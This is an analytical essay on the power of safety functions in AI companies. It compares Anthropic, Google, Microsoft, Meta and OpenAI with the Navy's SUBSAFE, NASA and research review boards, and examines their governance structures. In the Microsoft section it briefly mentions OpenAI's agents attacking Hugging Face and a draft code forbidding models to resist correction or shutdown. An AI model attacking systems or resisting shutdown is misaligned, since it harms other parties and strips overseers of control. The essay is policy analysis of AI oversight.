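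A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. The spokesperson defended the company in general terms without answering the statement point by point. Amodei's essay, published 12 days after the statement, comes closer to answering it. He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also concedes that it has made many mistakes.

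### A strong officer or determined founders?

Either a powerful safety function or powerful founders who care about safety could explain the delays. The first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both founders of Anthropic, and both had worked with Amodei on the research that showed how reliably models improve as they get larger. A founder in that post has technical knowledge and standing that an outsider might lack. But when that founder agrees with the chief executive, nobody can tell whether the office has any power of its own.

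On the scoring sheet, the officer earns at least one point for the veto. The officer probably earns two for involvement, because the post covers development decisions, and two for information, because the company's specialists test the models themselves. An effect on projects is documented, but there is no public case in which the officer stopped one against research managers' wishes. The policy does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, so that item is best left blank.

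The order of events suggests that Anthropic's safety decisions followed its founders' judgment more closely than any fixed rule. They held Claude back in 2022, when no policy required it. In February 2026 they concluded that pausing alone might do harm, and the company dropped its promise to pause. In November Amodei wanted more time and announced a delay that he presented as voluntary. The best evidence on the other side is the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which followed from a threshold the company had set in advance.

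A refusal by an officer who was not a founder, despite the chief executive's recorded objection, would be much stronger evidence that the safety function is independent. So would a delay that lasted through a missed revenue target or a sharp fall in the share price. The departure of the Amodeis would also test the office, because a strong one should keep its powers under a chief executive who finds them inconvenient. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and two other organizations access similar to an employee's, so they might learn who first asked for the November delays and who opposed them.

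Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The company announced safe superintelligence as its only goal and product, which makes it an even clearer example than Anthropic of a laboratory founded around safety. However, it has disclosed little about its research or about who could stop it, so its example does not yet help separate the effects of a founder's convictions from those of a safety body's power.

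## Can a safety function added later become strong?

Google, Microsoft and Meta all had large AI research groups before they set up bodies to review the ethics of their AI work. Unlike Anthropic, none of them was founded by people worried about AI. They are examples of companies adding such bodies by choice once the work was under way, whereas the US Navy and NASA added their safety functions after people had died.

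### Google's outsiders and insiders

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google's head of global affairs, Walker (2019), named eight members, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year to discuss hard issues such as facial recognition, but it had no say over any product.

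The council never met. One member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter demanding her removal for what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*). Three days later Google ended the council. This was easy because nothing at Google depended on it, whereas a university that dissolved its IRB would have to stop most of its federally funded research on people.

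Google also created an internal group, the Ethical AI team, in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led it. In 2020 Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine. Google asked her to withdraw it, according to *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020), and in December she left. She said Google had fired her, while Google insisted she had resigned. In February 2021 Mitchell announced that Google had fired her too, Fortune (2021) reported. The company accused her of moving confidential documents out of its systems.

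Google could release a product without the approval of its Ethical AI team, which needed its managers' approval to publish a paper. More than 2,600 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, but she did not return. Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new center for responsible AI, and in May 2021 she said that her team would double to 200 researchers. Google planned this growth just after losing the two people who had led the work, so headcount is a poor measure of a safety function's power.

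By 2026, Google DeepMind had a Launch Review forum that approved the release of new models (Google, 2026). The laboratory also houses the safety councils set up by 2023. An AGI Futures Council, whose members are senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, complements the forum. Together they have more formal power than the outside council or the Ethical AI team ever had, but all their members work for the company or sit on its board.

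### What survived at Microsoft

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's research director, and Brad Smith, its president, founded the Aether committee in 2016. It was advisory, but in its first year a working group proposed a test for "sensitive" uses of AI, meaning products or sales that might seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. Microsoft teams had to send such projects for review before deployment, and the hardest cases went to the company's senior leaders, according to *Aether Committee*, on Eric Horvitz's website.

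In a 2018 lecture, Horvitz said that the committee "has teeth" and that Microsoft had given up significant sales, GeekWire reported. He had co-founded the committee, so he was not a neutral witness. But the next year Smith said publicly that Microsoft had turned down a California police agency that wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras, because the system would probably have led officers to stop too many innocent women and members of minorities. Aether thus seems to have had more real than formal authority, perhaps because one of its founders was the company's president. By then it had more than 100 employees as members, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019).

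In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new Office of Responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, this office sets company-wide rules and reviews sensitive cases, while Aether keeps an advisory role. Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel matters.

Another Microsoft group, ethics and society, helped designers apply the company's principles to their products. It had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording made after the first cut. In it, John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to get OpenAI's models to customers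 was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same.

The team had also written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which could produce pictures almost indistinguishable from living artists' work. The team proposed blocking artists' names in requests. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting this proposal, although the company said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

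The Office of Responsible AI survived the same pressure. Microsoft's "responsible AI community", which includes employees with other duties, grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* lists more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about 12 reviews per working day. These figures show how many reviews take place, but not how often a reviewer's objection stops anything.

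Smith and Scott jointly lead the Responsible AI Council, which oversees the program every quarter. According to Montgomery, Scott was also one of the two executives who wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. This arrangement gives the program access to people who can get things done, but a dispute between safety and speed may go to someone who is responsible for both.

Microsoft has a separate policy for its most capable models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Staff test a model during and after training for signs of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Executive officers or their delegates then decide whether to deploy it. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. It left this promise in place when it revised the policy in February 2026, the same month Anthropic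 dropped a similar one. However, the policy does not give anyone outside management the power to decide that a pause is necessary.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach counts as a failure even if the model completes its task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July a "warning shot", but the company started the code before the attack. It had been in development for five to six months, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The code covers how models should behave and does not change who at Microsoft can stop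 a release.

### Meta under two kinds of review

For one week in January 2012, Facebook, as Meta was then called, altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users to see whether their friends' moods affected their own. Some saw fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. This had tiny effects on what they wrote, but when the study appeared in June 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked users for permission. The IRB at Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that it did not need to review the study because Facebook had already collected the data. Facebook had not needed an IRB of its own because the study had no federal grant.

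That October the company announced stricter internal review. A panel of senior employees from its research, engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would consider proposals on sensitive subjects, such as people's emotions. Like an IRB, the panel considered studies before they began, but the company chose all its members and could change or abolish the process at any time.

Meta's safety teams had less protection. In September 2022 the company disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who advised product groups on possible harms. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on problems such as unfair treatment by the company's algorithms, and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to work on safety there. Like OpenAI's 2026 merger, the move could make the specialists better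 informed, but they no longer worked outside the product group.

Facebook's privacy compliance officers gained a protection against dismissal that neither Microsoft's nor Google's ethics staff had. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Facebook for $5 billion. Its order requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. An independent committee of the board must approve the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and only that committee can remove them, so the chief executive cannot dismiss them by himself. By early 2025 Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, said it had more than 3,000 people working on privacy.

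The order requires the reviews to continue, but managers still have a good deal of influence over how thorough they are. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have automated systems do up to 90 percent of its product risk assessments, including those for privacy. The company said that people would still handle new and complicated questions.

Meta's framework for its most advanced AI, published in February 2025, leaves release decisions to the company's senior managers. In 2026, its AI safety staff therefore had a far less protected position than its privacy officers.

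### SUBSAFE and the loss of the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators believe that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints with a new method, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel. Of the joints tested, 14 percent were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints in all.

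Less than two months later the Navy created a submarine safety program called SUBSAFE. The Navy had operated submarines since 1900, so this was very late on every clock. In testimony to Congress, Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, explained how the program works. Its purpose is narrow: to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure that the submarine can surface if water gets in. Fires, weapons and the reactor belong to other programs. Certification proceeds as follows:

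1. The Navy writes the safety requirements into its contracts for building and repair.
2. Workers keep signed records of materials, welds and tests. Without such "objective quality evidence", the Navy will not certify the work, no matter who did it or how well.
3. Auditors check a sample of the records and the installed equipment.
4. The program manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Any of them can stop the process until an issue is resolved.
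5. The official approves sea trials. A second review must follow before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

A submarine therefore stays restricted until these people agree it is safe. Program managers, who are responsible for cost and schedule, cannot waive a safety requirement, because only technical specialists with written authority can approve an exception. The hearings on the Thresher also strengthened the position of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program. *Effects of the USS Thresher Disaster upon Submarine Safety and Deep-Submergence Capabilities* (Callaghan, 1987) describes how Rickover used the hearings to promote his own system of strict standards.

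From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, describes the causes as unknown.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years after 1963. But the early decades included primitive boats and two world wars. Between the end of the Second World War and the creation of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years, which would mean about ten in 60 years. One of those three sank after a fire and one after a collision, so the Thresher may be the only one that SUBSAFE could have saved. One loss in 18 years implies 3.3 in 60 years. If such losses happen independently and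 at a constant rate, the probability of having none is

e^(−3.3), or about 4 percent.

The record is thus good evidence that something improved, but it is much weaker evidence than the comparison of 16 with one suggests. Better designs and training must have contributed too. The case for SUBSAFE itself rests partly on how it works and on incidents such as that of USS San Francisco, which hit an underwater mountain at high speed in 2005. One sailor died, but the crew surfaced the submarine and brought it back to port.

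SUBSAFE also weakened with age. In 1984 the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation, and in September 1985 it set up an independent office for submarine safety and quality assurance. This office's audits and a panel of senior experts found that, just over 20 years after SUBSAFE began, past success had made people complacent and they were beginning to treat standards as goals instead of requirements.

The audits also could not catch everything, because certification relied on the people who produced the evidence. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel intended for Navy submarines between 1985 and 2017.

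### NASA after three accidents

NASA had as much reason as the Navy to fear another accident. After the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967, Congress created an outside safety advisory panel, and NASA set up a new safety office for human space flight. But this attention to safety did not last. According to figures Senator Al Gore released in 1986, NASA had cut its quality-control staff by about 70 percent since 1970.

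In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned that cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. NASA managers discussed the warning with the company by telephone, but nobody invited the safety staff to the call. The presidential commission that investigated the accident titled its chapter on this subject "The Silent Safety Program". On the commission's recommendation, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator.

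The shuttle program still paid for much of the safety work on the shuttle, and the headquarters office did not directly control the safety staff at the space centers, so the safety function was less independent than it looked. Safety staff had been absent from the decisive discussion in 1986. During Columbia's last flight in 2003, they attended the meetings at which managers discussed the foam that had struck the wing, but the investigators found that the safety staff were passive and did not pass on the engineers' concerns.

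NASA also had a chance to learn from SUBSAFE when it and the Navy began comparing safety practices in August 2002. According to Sullivan, forty people from the Navy spent January 13 to 17, 2003, at Kennedy Space Center, where NASA briefed them on how it certified the shuttle as safe. Columbia launched from there on January 16, during the visit. Knowing about a better design evidently did not help NASA while the old managers kept the power to waive requirements.

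After the Columbia disaster, NASA gave engineers and safety specialists separately funded lines of authority, so that they could take objections past a project's managers. In August 2024, it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts because of doubts about the thrusters, although Boeing believed the capsule could carry them safely. NASA's leaders mentioned Challenger and Columbia when they explained the decision. The capsule landed without trouble, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip, but a safety function has to intervene before disaster is certain.

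### Money that waits at Stanford

In 2020 Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover harms to society that IRBs don't consider. Although Stanford had been doing AI research for more than half a century by then, each new project now goes through the review early. The review's designers had no legal power over their colleagues, so they persuaded the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds AI research, to withhold grants until researchers had completed the review.

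Applicants describe the risks their project could create for society and how they plan to reduce them. After the institute judges a project's scientific merit, a panel of professors from several fields reads these statements and sends comments. If the panel has serious concerns, it discusses them with the researchers, who may have to change their plans before the institute releases the grant.

Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues published the first year's results, covering 41 proposals, in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people a project would affect, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. In surveys and interviews, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and every researcher was willing to go through it again.

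The 58 percent is self-reported by a small group, and the study had no comparison group of similar projects that went without a review. The researchers' unanimous willingness to return could mean that the review was useful or that it was undemanding. Still, 58 percent is much higher than the 3 to 4 percent of proposals in which boards in the 1970s Michigan survey required changes to the scientific design. The two figures measure different things, but Stanford's panel reached researchers before they had hired anyone or collected any data, when changes were easy to make.

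### What California and the European Union require

Until recently, AI companies could decide for themselves whether to have a safety function. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, changed this for companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The plan must describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation for reporting them.

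But a company can satisfy the law with a safety team that has no power to stop anything, as long as the company's published plan doesn't promise that power. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, which companies can sign as a way to show that they comply, is more specific about safety functions. Signatories must divide responsibility for risk among several levels of the company and give the responsible people enough money, staff, information and computing power, though the code does not set a share of the budget for safety. They must not go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they have set in advance. Meta refused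 to sign the code but still has to comply with the act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model or take it off the market. For the company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

| | IRB mandate | California's SB 53 | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
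| Who reviews the work | A board with at least one outside member | Whoever the company chooses | Company staff, often with outside evaluators |
| If the reviewers object | The study cannot begin | The company's own plan applies | The company decides under its own criteria |
| Main sanction | Loss of federal research funds | Fine of up to $1 million | Large fine or removal from the market |

Europe's sanction resembles the 2001 suspension at Johns Hopkins because it threatens the whole business. Neither Europe's rules nor California's create a body like an IRB, whose refusal the institution cannot overrule. California's law is closest to the American system of 1966, in which institutions described their own review procedures. The government made IRB approval binding eight years later.

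The new rules have already affected what safety staff do. Microsoft revised its framework after the EU finished its code and California and New York passed their laws, according to the framework's list of changes. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, and it now tests every model that these laws cover. Executive officers still make the final decision.

### Why some late bodies became strong

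The clearest comparison is within Microsoft, where the ethics and society team and the Office of Responsible AI faced the same executives and the same pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft eliminated the team, whose advice product groups could ignore, while the office, which ran a mandatory review of sensitive projects, grew. Other differences may have mattered, such as the office's role in preparing the company for regulation. But at Stanford and in the Navy, people also needed something from the safety function before they could continue. Stanford researchers took part because their grants depended on it, and a Navy submarine cannot go to sea without its certificate.

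Independent safety bodies achieved little without this kind of control. Google's outside council, the most independent of them, lasted nine days. NASA's headquarters safety office reported to the top of the agency from 1986, but it did not control the shuttle program's budget or grant its waivers.

Fear of another accident can create a safety function, but it doesn't keep one strong. NASA lost Columbia after it had already lost Apollo 1 and Challenger, and even SUBSAFE grew lax within about two decades. In annual training, the Navy deliberately keeps the memory alive by playing staff a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and reminding them that people were dying as it happened. The audits probably matter more, because they can reveal complacency before an accident does. The Navy set up its independent audit office four months before Challenger was lost.

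The external mandate is the hardest factor to judge. It made IRBs strong, and it protects Meta's privacy officers from their chief executive. But SUBSAFE became strong under the Navy's own rules, although Congress was watching. The Navy had an unusual incentive because its own people would die if a submarine failed. Many of the designers and senior managers also go on a new submarine's sea trials, so their safety depends on the work they have approved. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have never worked for the company that built it, and its executives can approve a release without taking a comparable risk. Because such companies lack the Navy's incentive, the pressure may have to come from a law or a funder.

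SUBSAFE inspectors can also test a weld against a written standard and point to the result, an advantage that no law can simply give an AI company. Microsoft's framework has detailed thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but none yet for loss of control and manipulation, because the company is still working out how to test for them. A reviewer who wanted to stop a model's scheduled launch on those grounds would have to rely on personal judgment. The Navy also took time to develop its standard, changing it 37 times in the first 11 years, but it could require certification while it was still improving the criteria.

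## Which founding documents hold under pressure?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted company law to restrain their managers much as SUBSAFE restrains managers in the Navy. They wrote their aims into certificates of incorporation, a charter and a trust agreement, and hoped these documents would still bind the companies when billions of dollars depended on the next model.

A founding document can make an early choice last if it states a purpose, gives someone a power, makes both hard to change and lets someone enforce them. Suppose a laboratory's charter says only that the laboratory will work safely, and five years later the directors dismiss the safety staff to save money. Neither the neighbors nor the staff can sue, because the charter gives them no rights, and the directors are unlikely to sue themselves. The directors would have to take the purpose more seriously if the charter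 also let a nearby university appoint two of them, go to court over breaches and veto amendments.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Such a corporation seeks profit but also names a public benefit in the certificate of incorporation that creates it. Its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

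A duty to balance leaves directors a lot of room. If they release a risky model early, they can say that the revenue will pay for safety research, and courts seldom second-guess such judgments. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack cannot sue under this law unless it owns enough stock. If the board proposes it, stockholders can also delete the public benefit by a majority of the votes, unless the certificate requires more.

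In 2023, when Anthropic explained why it wanted a further safeguard, it accepted that being a public benefit corporation allows its directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it, since only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors. The company has also promised to report its progress every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has five headings, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Outsiders can use the report to hold the company to what it has said, but the company chose the headings and wrote the assessment.

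### OpenAI from certificate to profit cap

OpenAI started with a legally stronger form. Its December 2015 certificate of incorporation created a nonprofit to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, not for anyone's private gain. The purpose clause did not mention safety. The legal form proved more important than the wording, because an American charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can take it to court if it doesn't.

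OpenAI wrote far more about safety in its Charter of April 2018. It said its primary duty was to humanity, and promised that if a careful, like-minded project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether the other project was careful and how close it was. Nobody had the right to challenge its judgment, and OpenAI could rewrite the Charter at any time.

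By then OpenAI wanted more computing power than its donors would pay for. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Returns for the first investors were capped at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit and that it might never make one. On paper, the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors.

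### Four days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to quit, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Four days later, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

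Nobody had to break or amend a document to reverse Altman's dismissal. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not make 770 people keep working for it. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Others may have admired Altman, or thought the board had explained its decision badly.

The crisis is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The crisis did test whether the directors could enforce a decision, but it doesn't show what would happen if they refused to release a dangerous model. Staff might be more sympathetic to that decision.

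In a paper that Gioino describes, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors who can overrule investors may achieve the opposite of what they want. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to install independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the partner permanent rights, which the directors had been trying to prevent, and later spun off its ice cream businesses.

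Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the third is Anthropic. Two failures are a small sample, and neither dispute was clearly about a technical danger. But people who lived through OpenAI's crisis seem to have reached a similar view. Neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, adopted such guardians when they founded their own companies.

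### What two attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have kept shares and run charitable programs while the company ran itself, and investors had made part of their money depend on a conversion. But OpenAI was a Delaware charity that worked in California, and the attorneys general of both states could have sued over its assets. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. That October the business became a public benefit corporation without profit caps, and the two officials agreed not to object on certain conditions:

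- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove every director of the company, although it owns only 26 percent of it.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures, up to halting a release, even if a model meets the company's own thresholds.
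- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The second condition is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance, and the third gives a safety body a veto. The founding choice still mattered ten years later, because no state official would have had the same standing to object if OpenAI had begun as an ordinary company. But the 2015 certificate contained none of these protections. Two officials obtained them because OpenAI needed their consent.

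Private enforcement has been less successful. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over OpenAI's turn toward profit, and a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

Another weakness of the committee's veto is that the committee, unlike an IRB, has to step in to prevent a release. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. If the committee's members have not had time to understand the model, it goes ahead. There is no public case of the committee halting a model, and the conditions did not keep OpenAI from moving its safety teams under a head of research in July 2026.

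Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," but she still thought the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, joined the foundation in September 2026 and attends the company's board without a vote.

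Fried doubts that these directors are any more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He told Gioino that if investors dislike the structure when OpenAI goes public, the company may ask the attorneys general to relax the terms. He was less worried about OpenAI removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation kept its veto.

### A trust without beneficiaries

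Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Its first investment documents also provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which would start electing directors in 2023. Before the committee had elected anyone, the company replaced it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as a couple's children, who can sue trustees who neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's purpose trust as the company's outside lawyers. They explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its aim mirrors the company's. Humanity cannot appear in court, so the trust agreement has to name who may sue on its behalf.

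The trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect directors. At first it could elect one of five, then two, then three, as dates passed or the company raised money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company reasoned that a young company often works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. Anthropic thus decided early on that the safeguard should gain its full power only after several years. Writing the dates down made the promise harder to forget, but the delay gave everyone time to renegotiate it.

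By early October 2026 the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four was empty, which left three directors on each side, and that the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could end the even split by filling the seat. But under the charter that Anthropic proposed for its listing, one of the trust's seats needs additional approval, as Sharma notes. Without that approval the trust would have three directors out of seven, one short of a majority.

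The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can request information, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees who oppose a release must persuade the directors or replace them, except in the few matters where the Responsible Scaling Policy requires the trustees' approval.

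A great deal therefore depends on who the trustees are. The company picked the first five, who included Christiano. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization, remained from that group. The other trustees at that point were Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. All are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

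### One share with 50.1 percent of the vote

The listing of November 2026 added a second center of power. Just before it, Anthropic planned to issue a single Class F share to a company that Anthropic's seven founders own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters and has no claim on profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

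The founders own far less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they have about 240 million ordinary shares each, or 1.68 billion together. He also reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares and a founders' stake of around 10 percent. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, but neither those gifts nor issuing new stock would reduce the votes of the Class F share.

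The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9 percent of the vote. The trust elects four directors and the founders' share of the vote decides the other three, so public investors cannot decide any board seat as long as the founders agree. This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, but it would equally protect the company from investors who thought it was being reckless.

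If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Their share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. The trust's share has no expiration date. Even if the trust lost its share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

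### How a vote to change the trust would work

According to Morley and colleagues, the 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust could elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time.

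An older version of the company's certificate also required at least 75 percent of the board to approve amendments that altered the trust's position, according to *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so if the trust had elected three of the directors, at least two of them had to agree.

The founders' share changes the arithmetic among stockholders. Suppose, as an invented rule, that a change to the trust needed 75 percent of the votes and that the Class F share counted for its usual 50.1 percent. If the founders were in favor, they would need another 24.9 points from the 49.9 that the other shares carry. The proportion of Class A votes they had to win would be

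(75 − 50.1) / 49.9, or 49.9 percent.

If the founders were united against the change, it would fail even if every other stockholder wanted it. If they were deadlocked, their votes would split in the same proportion as the others, so the change would need 75 percent of Class A votes. Under a rule like this, united founders could block the trust's removal by themselves, but they would need about half of the other votes to remove it.

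The real arrangement also gives non-founder employees Class E stock, which votes on certain limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some issues. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the trust is safe as long as either group supports it.

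Before the listing, people disagreed about whether investors should be able to remove the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the threat of removal alone could keep trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. Fried thought this threat made the design workable, because trustees who fear removal will not go too far. Both expected the trustees to back down in a serious conflict with investors. With the new shares, the founders' opinion matters much more to the trustees, and the public's much less.

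### Who can sue

The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can sue to enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma, other stockholders can too, but only if they hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The 10 percent calculation excludes the founders' share and any shares the trustees own.

Before the listing, KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, ten percent of which is $150 billion. Nonvoting shares don't count, so the necessary stake would be smaller, but very few investors could afford it. For a suit over the balance of public benefit and profit, $2 million worth of shares is enough. Investors who first bought at the listing also cannot meet the one-year condition before November 2027.

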